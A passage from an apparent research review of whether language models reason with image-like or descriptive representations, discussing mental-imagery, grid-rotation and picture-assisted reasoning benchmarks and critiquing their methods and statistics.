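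People sometimes have trouble recognizing shapes that combine pieces of a remembered figure's parts. In a 1974 experiment that Finke and colleagues describe, people remembered a star made of two overlapping triangles. They easily recognized a triangle as part of the star, but rarely a parallelogram, which uses pieces of both triangles. A researcher could give a language model the same comparison, with the figures described in words. If the model had trouble only with shapes that combine pieces of different parts, it would probably be using a description, although a system with a picture might have the same trouble if it grouped lines into familiar shapes.

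Chambers and Reisberg also objected to earlier studies in which people named a rotated letter, because someone who turns an N on its side could go through the alphabet and check each letter against the image until reaching Z. Finke and colleagues chose figures whose names would be hard to guess in advance. A reasoning model can still propose "anchor", "mushroom" and "umbrella" in its written reasoning and check each against the parts, so a correct name doesn't show that it recognized the figure without guessing.

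### Sixty items for people and models

McCarty and Morales used 60 items. They reworded 12 from Finke and colleagues for clarity and wrote 48 new ones. In one new item, the solver imagines two touching lowercase o's side by side, adds a third on top in the middle, and attaches a v underneath. The result could look like balloons, a bunch of flowers or ice cream.

The human baseline came from 100 people recruited online, who each answered 15 items. They listened to recorded instructions, because seeing a letter on a screen might influence the shape they imagined. The recordings added a code word to each letter ("a B, as in Bravo"). People could replay the recordings but were not allowed to draw. The models read the instructions as text.

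Because many items have several reasonable answers, McCarty and Morales recruited 376 other people as graders. Each grader saw a drawing of the figure that the instructions should produce and rated how well a given answer represented it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The graders gave high marks to literal answers, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d, even when told not to, so McCarty and Morales also graded all 1,911 different answers themselves. The final grade averages their mean rating with the other graders' mean rating, so half of it depends on two people who knew the intended answer.

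The grade measures how well a name fits the intended figure. A solver could assemble the figure wrongly and still give a good name, or assemble it correctly and fail to name it. Finke and colleagues could tell these cases apart because their students drew what they had imagined.

### Scores and statistics

McCarty and Morales report each solver's total as a share of the maximum possible score. The table converts these shares to mean grades out of 5. Because the lowest possible grade is 1, it also shows how far each mean is along the range from 1 to 5.

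| Solver | Mean grade | Share of the possible range |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.74 | 43% |
| o3 | 3.21 | 55% |
| o3-Pro | 3.33 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 | 59% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.04 | 26% |

With high reasoning effort, o3, o3-Pro and GPT-5 all scored significantly higher than people on McCarty and Morales's test (p < .00001). McCarty and Morales had lowered the significance threshold from .05 to .0038 to allow for 13 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini scored about the same as people, and the other models tested without pictures scored lower.

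However, those p-values are much too small and overstate the evidence against chance, because the test treated every point as a separate success or failure. For o3, three runs of 60 items produced 180 answers, but the test treated them as 900 results because each answer could earn five points.

People answered "I don't know" or something similar 54 times, and the models never did. This may have slightly favored the models, because a guess can earn partial credit. Even if all 54 replies got the lowest grade and each guess would have earned 3 points, guessing would have raised the human mean by only about 0.07.

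Although the models' average is higher, they may not solve the items as people do. McCarty and Morales (2026), in *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, report that people and models made very different mistakes on many of the items. Models agreed with each other more than people did, but individual human answers often earned higher grades. Some mistakes came from wrong proportions, which can turn a balloon with a string and a bow into a stick figure. Either a description that omitted the sizes of the parts or a badly scaled image could cause this mistake.

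### Less reasoning and generated pictures

GPT-5's mean score fell from 3.35 at high reasoning effort to about 2.97 at medium, 2.53 at low and 2.04 at minimal. At minimal effort, where the model has to do most of its computation inside its layers, it scored well below people.

One explanation is that GPT-5 keeps track of the figure by describing it in writing after each step. But longer reasoning also gives a model more room to suggest names and check them. A researcher could separate these explanations by asking about the assembled figure, such as whether the curved side of the D is now at the top, before asking for its name. If GPT-5 answered those questions just as accurately with minimal reasoning but named fewer figures correctly, the extra reasoning would mainly be helping it search for a name.

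When McCarty and Morales had o3 draw the figure at each step and use the drawings to answer, its score fell from 64.1% to 55.3% of the maximum, which is about the same as people's score. More reasoning no longer helped, since scores at medium and high effort differed by only half a point, compared with 7.7 points without pictures. The image generator may have put the parts together wrongly, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether accurate pictures would help.

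### Three explanations for the models' success

McCarty and Morales offer three explanations for the models' success. The first is that language is enough, and the model reasons about the parts in words or something like words. The second is that the model learned from images what things look like but stores that knowledge as a description. The third is that the model may have spatial imagery, which covers how things are arranged, without object imagery, which includes how they look. For example, it might represent where the J sits under the D without representing the appearance of either letter. The third explanation doesn't specify the format of the representation, because both a grid and a list can record an arrangement.

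McCarty and Morales have made their claim more cautious. In the title of their 2025 paper, they claimed "evidence for propositional reasoning-based mental imagery", and in the abstract they called the models "text-only". They argued that the best models had no known built-in access to image processing during the task. In a footnote, they acknowledged that some models had learned from images but argued that the models' internal vectors were not visual. In their 2026 conference abstract, they suggest only that a "(quasi-)propositional format" might be enough, and they warn that similar scores can come from different computations.

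The best models, o3, o3-Pro and GPT-5, are unsuitable for testing the first explanation because they take images as well as text. They may have learned from pictures that an umbrella has a domed top and a hooked handle, or that a D has one straight side.

In early trials, McCarty and Morales gave the 12 original items to five open models, including Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B, and only one solved a single item. These models were much weaker in general, so their poor results don't show that a model needs images in training.

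A fairer test would compare a strong reasoning model with no image training, such as GPT-OSS-120B, with an image-trained model of similar ability on other tasks. If the text-only model did equally well, image training would not be necessary to do well on the test, but the format of the model's internal representations would still be unknown.

### Turning a grid of characters

People can also build a figure from positions alone. Finke and colleagues describe a 1985 study by Hollins in which people imagined a grid and filled in squares as the experimenter read out the squares' coordinates. The filled squares formed a dog, a telephone or another object, and people could name it about half the time.

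For a model, the researcher can type the grid directly. Suppose that the grid has *n* rows and *n* columns, numbered from 0 at the top left. Turning it 90 degrees clockwise moves each cell as follows:

(row, column) → (column, *n* − 1 − row)

A cell's old column number becomes its new row number, and its old distance from the bottom row becomes its new column number. On a 4-by-4 grid, a mark at (0, 1) moves to (1, 3).

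```
before      after 90° clockwise
. X . .     . . . .
. . . .     . . . X
. . . .     . . . .
. . . .     . . . .
```

For a half turn, the rule is (row, column) → (*n* − 1 − row, *n* − 1 − column), which moves the mark to (3, 2). Writing all the grid's characters in reverse order produces the same turn without using coordinates.

A system that applies these rules directly should do no worse at 180 degrees than at 90, and the shortcut might help it do better. A system that turns an image in small steps should need about twice as many steps for 180 degrees. But a model could also reach 180 degrees by applying the quarter-turn rule twice, so this comparison alone can't show which method a system uses.

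Angles that don't fit the grid help separate these possibilities. At 45 degrees, most cells don't land exactly on other cells, so neither rule applies. The solver has to measure each mark's position from the center of the grid and use sines and cosines, or estimate the result in some other way.

| How the model turns the grid | 45° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a separate rule for each turn | Hard | Easy | Easy, perhaps the easiest |
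| Repeats the quarter-turn rule | Hard | Easy | About twice the work of 90° |
| Turns an image in small steps | About half the work of 90° | Moderate | About twice the work of 90° |

The question for such angles could be which cell the mark ends up nearest to. In the example above, let *u* be the mark's distance to the right of the grid's center and *v* its distance above the center, so that *u* = −0.5 and *v* = 1.5. A clockwise turn through θ gives

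u′ = u cos θ + v sin θ
v′ = v cos θ − u sin θ

At 30 degrees the mark is 0.32 to the right and 1.55 up, which is nearest to (0, 2). At 60 degrees it is nearest to (0, 3), and at 90 degrees it reaches (1, 3). Marks in the corners would leave the grid at 45 degrees, so the researcher should not place marks there.

If a model finds rotations of 90 and 180 degrees easy but the angles between them hard, it is probably using a rule. It could still be using an image-like format, because a rule can move every cell of a stored grid as well as every entry on a list. To test for the difference, the researcher could add marks while keeping the grid the same size, which would make a list longer but leave the number of cells in a full grid unchanged. The model should choose the turned grid from four options, because a written list of the marks would get longer in either case.

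#### Scoring the answers

When a model writes out the whole rotated grid, the share of correct cells is a misleading score. On a 10-by-10 grid with five marks, a model that copies the original unchanged gets at least 90 of the 100 cells right. Exact match is a better main score, with the share of marks in the right place as a second measure.

Wrong answers can show what the model did. For the mark at (0, 1), the most informative ones are:

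- (2, 0), which results from turning the grid counterclockwise;
- (1, 0), which results from swapping row and column but leaving out the subtraction;
- (3, 2), which results from turning the grid 180 degrees;
- (0, 3), where the mark would be after about 60 degrees.

An answer like (0, 3) could mean that a gradual turn stopped too soon or that the model misjudged the row by one. On a larger grid, these mistakes usually lead to different cells. If a model's answers often fell short along the curved path of the rotation, and did so more on larger turns, that would be better evidence for gradual rotation than a fall in accuracy alone.

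### The same items as characters and as pictures

The grid in a text-only test already has a spatial layout, which the model receives as a sequence of tokens. Giving the same items as pictures shows whether the form of the input matters. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) presented SPACE, one of the first benchmarks to do this on a large scale. SPACE includes 15 tests adapted from research on people and other animals, all but one given in both characters and pictures. The models tested were from 2024.

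| Task | GPT-4o, characters | GPT-4o, pictures | People, characters | People, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental rotation | 41.9% | 33.3% | 90.0% | 78.5% |
| Perspective taking | 55.5% | 26.5% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Adding two grids of dots | 93.5% | 40.5% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

Guessing would score 25% on each task. The mental rotation scores for the picture and character versions can't be compared fairly, because the picture version used Shepard and Metzler's solid objects and the character version used flat shapes with a restricted set of rotations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the character version substantially easier, and people also found it easier.

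The picture and character versions of the other two tasks match more closely. In perspective taking, the solver imagines standing beside one object and facing a second, and gives the direction of a third. In the grid task, the solver combines two grids by simple rules, such as ignoring red dots. People did about equally well in both versions of these tasks, while GPT-4o did far better with characters. It could evidently combine two grids given as text, so its low score with pictures doesn't mean it couldn't follow the rules.

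GPT-4o may have had trouble locating the dots in the pictures, or it may have located them correctly but been worse at comparing and combining positions that came from a picture. The SPACE results fit both explanations, but a later study checked the first one directly.

#### Remembering where the X was

In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models a spatial *n*-back task, a common test of working memory in people. The model received a series of grids, each with an X in one cell. After every grid, it said whether the X was in the same place as *n* grids earlier, where *n* was 1, 2 or 3. One version presented the grids as characters and the other as pictures. Both used the same sequences and, apart from the grids, the same instructions.

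The main comparison was between Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its vision-language counterpart. The text-only model did best, while the vision-language model did slightly worse with characters and much worse with pictures. The order was the same for a larger Qwen pair and for a pair of Llama models.

Before the main task, Liang and colleagues showed the models single grids and asked for the row and column of the X. The vision-language model was better at this with pictures, and its advantage grew with grid size.

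| Grid | X located correctly, characters | X located correctly, pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 70.0% | 78.5% |
| 4 × 4 | 63.5% | 82.0% |
| 5 × 5 | 58.0% | 77.0% |
| 7 × 7 | 53.5% | 80.5% |

So difficulty finding the X does not explain why pictures led to worse results in the main task. But this result doesn't show that the model had a better spatial representation of the character grids. Two character grids with the X in the same place are identical strings, and language models get a lot of practice at spotting repeated text. The model could have recognized a match without working out where the X was.

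Both models' accuracy fell when Liang and colleagues asked for a comparison with the grid two or three steps back. The researchers measured the decision margin between "match" and "non-match" on every trial and found that it tracked whether the X was in the same place as in the previous grid, whatever comparison the instructions asked for. The models had largely stopped doing the task as instructed, so their errors give little evidence about how well they remembered older positions or whether an image had faded.

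A researcher can look for the same problem in a rotation test. When the instructions specify a 180-degree turn, the model may give a higher probability to the result of a 90-degree turn than to the correct result. Its low score at 180 degrees would then come from doing the wrong turn rather than doing the right turn badly.

### Larger grids

A larger grid can make a test easier or harder. In the *n*-back study, models generally did better on larger grids, because the X was less likely to return to a recent position by chance. The chance that a randomly placed X lands on a particular earlier position is 1 in 9 on a 3-by-3 grid and 1 in 49 on a 7-by-7 grid. On the smallest grids, the vision-language model often answered "non-match" on nearly every trial.

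Finding and moving a single mark is much harder for models on larger grids. *Stuck in the Matrix* (Bai, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on grids of up to 300 rows and columns. In the quadrant task, the model named the quarter of the grid that contained an X. In the reflection task, it gave the coordinates of the X after a flip across the middle of the grid. The paper did not test rotation, but reflection, like rotation, has a simple rule. For example, a left-right flip moves (row, column) to (row, *n* − 1 − column).

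| Model | Quadrant, smallest grids | Quadrant, largest grids | Reflection, smallest grids | Reflection, largest grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 22% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 35% | 14% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98% | 61% | 62% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 98% | 58% | 70% | 0% |

Each figure is an average over five grid sizes, with ten runs at each setting, so differences of a few points mean little. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle larger grids.

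Most of the errors behind the fall to 0% came from misplacing the X before reflecting it. Bai and colleagues checked whether each answer was correct for the position where the model had placed the X. Claude's reflections were always correct by that standard, with and without reasoning, so its errors came from the initial placement. The two GPT models also made mistakes in the reflection itself, and on some grids only 20% of their answers were correct for the position they had started from.

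In the quadrant task, a model can misplace the X by several cells and still name the right quarter, but in a rotation test that asks for an exact cell, even a small reading error makes the answer wrong. The researcher should therefore ask for the mark's original position in a separate conversation, as in the reading check for folding tests, and score the rotation both from the true position and from the one the model gives. The instructions should also say whether counting starts at 0 or 1, and from which corner, because otherwise the scorer may mark a correct rotation wrong.

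#### Reading along rows and columns

Part of the difficulty is that vertical neighbors in a grid are further apart in the text input than horizontal ones, and the gap grows with the grid. If every cell and every line break is one token, the cell to the right of a given cell is the next token, while the cell below is *n* + 1 tokens later on an *n*-by-*n* grid. That distance is 5 tokens on a 4-by-4 grid and 101 on a 100-by-100 grid.

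In another task, Bai and colleagues hid a word among other letters and asked models for its coordinates. On average, models did best when the word ran from left to right, second best from right to left, and worst from bottom to top, probably partly because text rarely runs vertically. This is a problem for rotation tests, because a model might find a 90-degree turn harder than a 180-degree turn only because the 90-degree turn changes rows into columns.

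Spacing also affects accuracy. In the original layout, each dot and the space after it formed one token. When Bai and colleagues removed the spaces, the GPT models' tokenizers merged up to 32 dots into a single token, and accuracy on the quadrant task improved. The longer tokens left fewer items to count and probably made the X stand out more. But a merged token covers several cells, which could make it harder to give the X's exact column. Researchers should check how the model splits the grid into tokens and repeat the test with another layout. If the effect of angle changes with the spacing, it doesn't measure rotation alone.

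### Reading a layout and drawing one

A verbal test can require the model to construct the layout itself. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, tested this with written descriptions of how up to eight objects are arranged, for example with one object to the left of another. In the drawing task, the model turned a description into a grid of ASCII characters, a standard set of typed characters. In the reading task, it turned such a grid into a description.

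| Model | Drawing | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.2% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.0% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.6% | 72.5% |

Every model was better at reading grids than at drawing them, by 13 to 27 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model can read a grid by looking at a few objects at a time, but to draw one it must place all the objects so that every stated relation holds.

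The models could still answer many questions about layouts they drew badly. GPT-4.1 got 85.8% of questions right from the description alone. If the lamp is directly to the left of the desk and the chair is directly below the lamp, a model can combine "left" with "below" to answer that the chair is to the "lower left" of the desk, without placing the other objects. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that language models store relations mainly as links between pairs.

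Huang and colleagues then compared three ways of answering the questions.

| Model | Description only | Draws a layout first | Receives the correct layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0% | 66.6% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 83.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.3% | 91.9% | 97.0% |

Drawing first made the answers slightly or clearly worse, while a correct layout improved them. The models could evidently use a good layout but often failed to produce one. A poor drawing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no internal layout, because the model may lose information when it converts that layout into rows of characters. A researcher who checks whether a model has assembled the umbrella correctly by asking for a drawing may also mistake a drawing error for an assembly error.

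Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to draw layouts from descriptions, which raised its drawing score from 29.2% to 67.9%. Its accuracy on questions from the description alone also rose, from 75.0% to 82.2%, even though it answered without drawing anything first. When they trained it to read layouts instead, that accuracy was 73.7%. They also report improvements on three other sets of spatial questions that involve no character grids.

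Huang and colleagues conclude that learning to draw gives the model spatial understanding it can use elsewhere. The training may have taught the model to form an internal layout, or it may equally have taught the model to give each object a row and column number and keep those numbers consistent, which would be a better description rather than an image. Giving the trained model the proposed image-scanning test, which varies the distance between landmarks, could help distinguish these possibilities.

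## Giving the model pictures to reason with

In Huang and colleagues' study, a correct grid of characters helped models answer questions about a layout, but a grid that the models drew themselves did not. Researchers have made the same comparison with real pictures by letting a model draw, receive or rotate images during a task and checking whether its answers improve. When a model scores lower with its own drawings, as o3 did on the umbrella items, it may have drawn the wrong figures or failed to use the right ones. To tell which, other studies compare several ways of supplying the pictures.

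### Five conditions

Suppose that a mental rotation item shows two cube figures 120 degrees apart. The experimenter can run it in five ways.

| Condition | What the model works with |
|---|---|
| Words only | The two drawings, with all reasoning in writing |
| Self-generated images | The two drawings, plus its own pictures of one figure after 40, 80 and 120 degrees |
| Oracle images | The two drawings, plus correct pictures of those three steps |
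| Rotation tool | The two drawings, plus a program that turns a figure on command and returns the new view |
| Full transcription | The coordinates of every cube, without drawings |

Comparing self-generated with oracle images shows how much drawing errors hurt the model's performance. Comparing oracle images with a words-only condition shows whether correct pictures help. A rotation tool also returns correct pictures, but the model has to choose the turns, so a model that succeeds with oracle images and fails with the tool probably can't choose the right ones. Transcribing a drawing into coordinates removes the need to read it. A model that does well with coordinates and badly with drawings can do the reasoning but can't extract the geometry from the picture.

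*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of three of these conditions. Nine fairly small open models were shown a picture of a short string and asked how it would read after a half turn (e.g. 86 becomes 98). Six of the models read at least 93% of the strings correctly, whether upright or already rotated. But the best of the nine got only 6.1% right when predicting the rotated string from the upright picture. Prediction was also much harder than reading when the strings were given as text, so difficulty with the pictures can't fully explain the low scores.

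Oracle images can reveal too much. In the cube example, the last image shows the figure after the full turn, so the model can ignore the others and compare two aligned drawings. The number of images also reveals the number of steps. In *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026) found a similar leak in earlier tests of step-by-step drawing, which stopped after the minimum number of moves needed to solve the puzzle. They attribute most of the method's gains to this leak. An experimenter could avoid both problems by leaving out the last image and giving every item the same number of images, with repeats where necessary.

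Asking for a picture also changes the task in other ways, because the model has to plan the picture and then process an extra image. Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, separated these effects on questions about small objects in detailed photographs. Qwen3-VL 8B first wrote a hint describing a helpful picture. It then got 60.2% of the questions right with the hint alone, 58.6% with a second copy of the original photograph, and 49.7% with a generated picture. Most of the loss therefore came from the content of the generated picture.

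### MentisOculi

*MENTISOCULI* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) compared more of these conditions than any other study here. Its benchmark has five tasks, each with five difficulty levels of 30 items, for a total of 750 items. The difficulty level depends on the smallest number of steps in a solution. Zeller and colleagues chose tasks that people would naturally solve by picturing them and that are hard to describe briefly.

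| Task | What the model must find | Effect of oracle images on Gemini's image-generating models |
|---|---|---|
| Form Board | The pieces that together fill an outline | Well above chance and above the text-only models |
| Hinge Folding | The turn at each hinge that folds a chain of shapes into an outline | Only caught up with the text-only models |
| Paper Fold | The opened sheet that matches a series of folds and a punch | Only caught up with the text-only models |
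| Rush Hour | The moves that let a red car out of a crowded lot | Not reliably above chance |
| Sliding Puzzle | The moves that restore a scrambled photograph | Not reliably above chance |

Gemini 3 Pro did best overall. The other models did not reliably beat chance even at level 1, except on Form Board. At level 5 every model scored at or below chance, so the easier levels are more useful for measuring the effect of pictures. Those comparisons are still rough because each level has only 30 items. If a model solves half of them, the 95% interval is about 18 points either side, which could hide a useful gain.

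#### Generated, latent and video images

The image-generating versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 often did worse than their text-only counterparts, and drawing gave neither model an advantage on Rush Hour. Errors in their drawings built up from one step to the next. In Rush Hour, for instance, cars appeared or vanished, and the lot sometimes gained an extra exit.

For Gemini 3, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of drawing, because the text-only and image-generating versions are separate models. The image version also often failed to draw anything, even after up to nine attempts, and Zeller and colleagues scored only the answers that came with images. That left 45 of the 150 items on Hinge Folding, though Gemini 3 drew pictures for every Rush Hour item. Including the answers without images barely changed the scores.

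Some models reason with latent visual tokens, which are vectors that the model learns to generate from the encodings of real images but never turns into an image. Zeller and colleagues trained two such systems, Mirage and Latent Sketchpad, on 1,000 Rush Hour puzzles. For comparison, they trained the same base models without the latent tokens. On the 150 test puzzles, Mirage solved 85 with latent tokens and 88 without, while Latent Sketchpad solved 50 with them and 63 without. The latent versions had no advantage even though they received more training and saw pictures of solution steps during it.

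Other work suggests that models of this kind barely use the tokens. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that replacing the tokens with uninformative ones had little or no effect on the answers of four systems. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026), even replacing them with random noise changed the answers only marginally.

Zeller and colleagues also asked two video models, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, to solve Rush Hour by generating a video of the cars moving. A program extracted the moves from each video, ignoring small visual flaws. Neither model beat chance at any level.

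#### Correct pictures

Oracle images should make the MentisOculi tasks much easier. On Form Board, they show the right pieces going into the outline one at a time, so the model only has to list them. On Rush Hour, they show the parking lot after every move, so the model could find the solution by checking which car had moved. Gemini's image-generating models succeeded on Form Board but not on Rush Hour. Giving the models the images one step at a time made no major difference, so the number of images was probably not the problem.

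These failures show that the models were poor at reading a solution off a series of pictures. They are weaker evidence about whether the models could imagine the steps, because the experimenter had already drawn them.

The failures also don't apply to every model that accepts images. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which answered in text only, both did better with oracle images. Zeller and colleagues mention this in an appendix, while their abstract emphasizes the failures of unified models. Zhu and colleagues found a similar split on six kinds of planning puzzle, including mazes and sliding blocks. Commercial vision-language models gained substantially from correct visual aids, while most open unified models solved almost no puzzles even with them.

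#### Rush Hour as text

Zeller and colleagues also described each Rush Hour puzzle fully in text, giving the size of the lot, the position of the exit, and every car's center, length, width, angle and direction of travel. One car, for instance, was 1.90 units long, centered at (8.12, 6.33) and turned 30 degrees. To solve the puzzle from this text, a model has to calculate where each sliding car would first hit something.

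Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 solved about as many puzzles from the text as people did from the pictures. The models could therefore plan the moves when given exact positions, and most of their trouble with the picture version came from reading the positions or keeping track of them as cars moved. The transcription is a descriptive format, so success with it doesn't show what format the models use when they start from a picture.

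#### Two sets of moves

If a unified model uses its images to plan, its images and text answers should solve the same puzzles. Zeller and colleagues extracted the moves from generated Rush Hour images and compared the results with the text answers. Even at level 1, about half of the puzzles that a model solved were solved only in the images or only in the text. At level 1, the images solved puzzles that the text missed, but from level 2 onwards the text did far better.

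The size of this split depends on how accurate the two methods are. If each independently solved two thirds of the puzzles, exactly half of the solved puzzles would be solved by only one method. So the result fits models that reason almost separately in text and in images, although the program that read moves from the images could have caused some of the disagreement.

#### People and reasoning effort

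The human results come from five PhD students, two of whom were the study's first authors and already knew the task. Zeller and colleagues wanted to estimate how well people can do at their best, so these scores aren't estimates of typical performance. The students had at most 30 seconds per puzzle and still solved more than 60% at level 5. When Zeller and colleagues counted only the correct answers that students gave within a shorter time, Gemini 3's results on the pictures fell between the students' results at 5 seconds and at 10 seconds.

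The students took longer on harder puzzles, whereas Gemini 3 used no more tokens at level 5 than at level 3. Zeller and colleagues conclude that models don't adapt their effort to spatial difficulty. But Gemini 3 may instead have stopped early on the hardest puzzles, since many of the models' wrong answers at high levels contained too few moves. The flat token count would then reflect failed attempts, and would not show whether a successful solution takes more work at higher levels.

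With oracle images, the token counts of Gemini 2.5's image version rose almost exactly in line with human response times across the five levels (R² = 0.99). This is weak evidence of a human-like process, because harder puzzles came with more oracle images, and a model that wrote a sentence or two about each image would show the same pattern. Gemini 3's token counts matched human times less closely, but it solved more of the hard puzzles.

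### A tool that rotates objects

*Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, by Sergio Hayashi and Nina Hirata, tested GPT-5.2 with a rotation tool on 40 problems from SpatialViz-Bench. Each problem shows a stack of cubes, and the task is to pick which of three other stacks can't be a rotated version of it. GPT-5.2 could send commands such as "left:30" to a program that stored a 3D model of each stack, and the program returned a picture from the new angle. Hayashi and Hirata instructed GPT-5.2 to use the program for at least five rounds, because it otherwise tended to answer immediately.

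| Condition | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No tool | 50.0% |
| Turning the stacks step by step | 50.0% to 62.5% (10 runs) |
| Asking for views from a full circle | 52.5% (one run) |
| Resetting stacks to a standard position | 85.0% to 97.5% |

Guessing would score 33.3%, and people scored 79.2% without a tool in the original benchmark study. With only 40 problems, the best step-by-step score has a 95% interval of about 15 points either side, so the tool may have helped a little or not at all. A newer model, GPT-5.4, scored between 45% and 52% with the same instructions.

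In the reset condition, GPT-5.2 could usually pick out the odd stack once the program had lined the stacks up. Matching stacks then looked identical, so the model didn't have to work out any rotation. Its difficulty was somewhere between requesting a rotation and recognizing a match.

Hayashi and Hirata used smaller tests to look for the cause of the trouble. GPT-5.2's errors in naming the direction of 15-degree turns, described earlier, suggest that it often couldn't tell how a stack had moved. In another test, the model had up to 12 rounds to turn one stack until it looked like another, and it succeeded in 14 of 80 cases. VGGT, a transformer trained to recover camera positions from photographs, calculated the right rotation in 41 of the same 80 cases without any feedback. This suggests that the transformer design isn't what prevents general models from estimating rotations, although VGGT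 also failed on many large turns.

In a final test, four image-generating models had to draw a stack after a 30-degree turn, and all four returned the original view. A model that can't roughly predict what a turn will do has to choose its commands more or less by trial and error.

The full-circle condition removed most of the need for prediction, since the model could request a series of views and look for one that matched. The model still scored only 52.5%. None of the views was guaranteed to match exactly, but Hayashi and Hirata thought the main problem was comparing so many pictures. The model tended to go back to describing the stacks in words, for example as a 2-by-2 plate with an extra cube, instead of looking for a matching view.

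They conclude that the model lacks basic abilities to perceive depth and motion and to predict the next view. The tests support the conclusions about motion and prediction better than the one about depth, because no test measured depth by itself.

o3 did much better when Budny and colleagues let it rotate pictures of letters. Letters turn only on the page, though, so a single angle brings them into line, whereas a cube stack can turn about three axes. *VisGym* (2026) has a task between the two, in which a model gets up to 100 steps to turn a circular picture until it is within 5 degrees of the original. An experimenter could record every command in such a task. If the number of turns rose with the starting angle, the model would be moving in small steps, but the steps would be in the tool's pictures and could be entirely absent from the model's own representation.

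### Changing the pictures to see whether they matter

A picture can affect a model's answers without improving its average score. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both effects with 1,200 problems, from geometry to photographs of robots. They removed problems that a model could usually solve from a written description of the image. The models could have a separate image editor highlight an object, crop the picture, add a label or draw a line.

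In the first of four conditions, the model reasoned only in words. In the second, it planned edits to the pictures, but nobody made them. In the third, it saw the edited pictures. In the fourth, the editor secretly changed something relevant to the answer.

| Model | Words only | Edits planned | Edits shown | Corrupted edits shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
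| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

Compared with words only, seeing the edits raised o3's score negligibly and lowered the other models' scores. The clearest sign that models used the pictures comes from the 200 problems about three-dimensional scenes. Averaged over the four models, accuracy on these was about 63% with words only, 64% with the edits shown and 50% with corrupted edits. The models relied on the edited pictures enough to be misled by corrupted ones, although normal ones barely helped.

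Corrupting the pictures also changed 33% to 54% of answers, depending on the model, across all 1,200 problems. That figure is harder to interpret because some answers would change if the model tried the same problem again. Running the models again with the same uncorrupted pictures would show how many.

Even the uncorrupted pictures were imperfect. A GPT-5.4 judge gave the planned edits an average score of at least 0.96 out of 1 for relevance, but scored the editor's accuracy in carrying them out at only about 0.6. More accurate pictures might have helped more.

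Yu and colleagues examined a sample of failures in their own study and reached a different diagnosis. They blamed 66% on a bad plan for the picture, 28% on the drawing and 6% on the final reasoning. The two studies set different standards. An edit that crops roughly the right part of a picture can count as relevant and still leave out the detail the model needs.

### When pictures help

Yu and colleagues tested 13 combinations of a vision-language model and an image generator. Generated pictures lowered accuracy in 106 of 130 comparisons, by 3.7 points on average. The exception was judging whether an object would fit in a given place, where accuracy rose in 12 of the 13 combinations, by up to 23.8 points. They suggest that a picture helps here because it can show the object already in place.

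The paper's own control casts some doubt on that explanation. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 8.9 points higher on this task with one of the generators than when it answered directly. In a separate run that kept the planning step the same, the generated picture added only 1.9 points (95% interval −5.7 to 8.6), so planning what to draw may have helped more than the picture itself.

Training a model to reason with pictures can also help. In *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL, an open unified model, to solve spatial tasks either in words alone or with words and generated pictures. The version with pictures did better on several tasks, including paper folding, but had no clear advantage on mazes or on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. MentisOculi tested unified models without such training, which may explain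 its negative results.

Wu and colleagues think that pictures help most when a situation is hard to describe in words, and that mazes are simple enough to solve without pictures. Their results fit this idea, but paper folding can be solved exactly by reflection, as described earlier. A model could have learned that solution in words, so its poorer performance with words alone may show how hard the written version was to learn from the training examples.

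### Inner format and outside pictures

A model that can't use an external picture might still have an image-like format inside it. The picture has to enter through the image encoder, and the model may be unable to connect the encoder's output with what it was already tracking. Wu and colleagues report evidence that their model tracked its position in a maze internally, without writing it down or drawing it, on a task where generated pictures gave no clear benefit. Wang and colleagues found that in one of the models that failed to predict rotated strings, internal activity became similar to that produced by seeing the rotated picture, even though the model's answer still leaned towards the original string. Both findings show that a model can contain information about a transformation that a test with pictures would miss, but neither shows that the internal state was image-like.

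Success with pictures is no better evidence of an image-like format, because the picture or the tool may do the part of the task that the test was meant to measure. In Hayashi and Hirata's reset condition, a program performed the rotation and GPT-5.2 only compared the results. A picture can also make a descriptive solution easier. In Zhu and colleagues' study, drawing a grid with coordinates over the puzzle raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on easy mazes from 25% to 90%, while correct pictures of each step left the score at 25%. The grid probably helped because the model could now write down where everything was.

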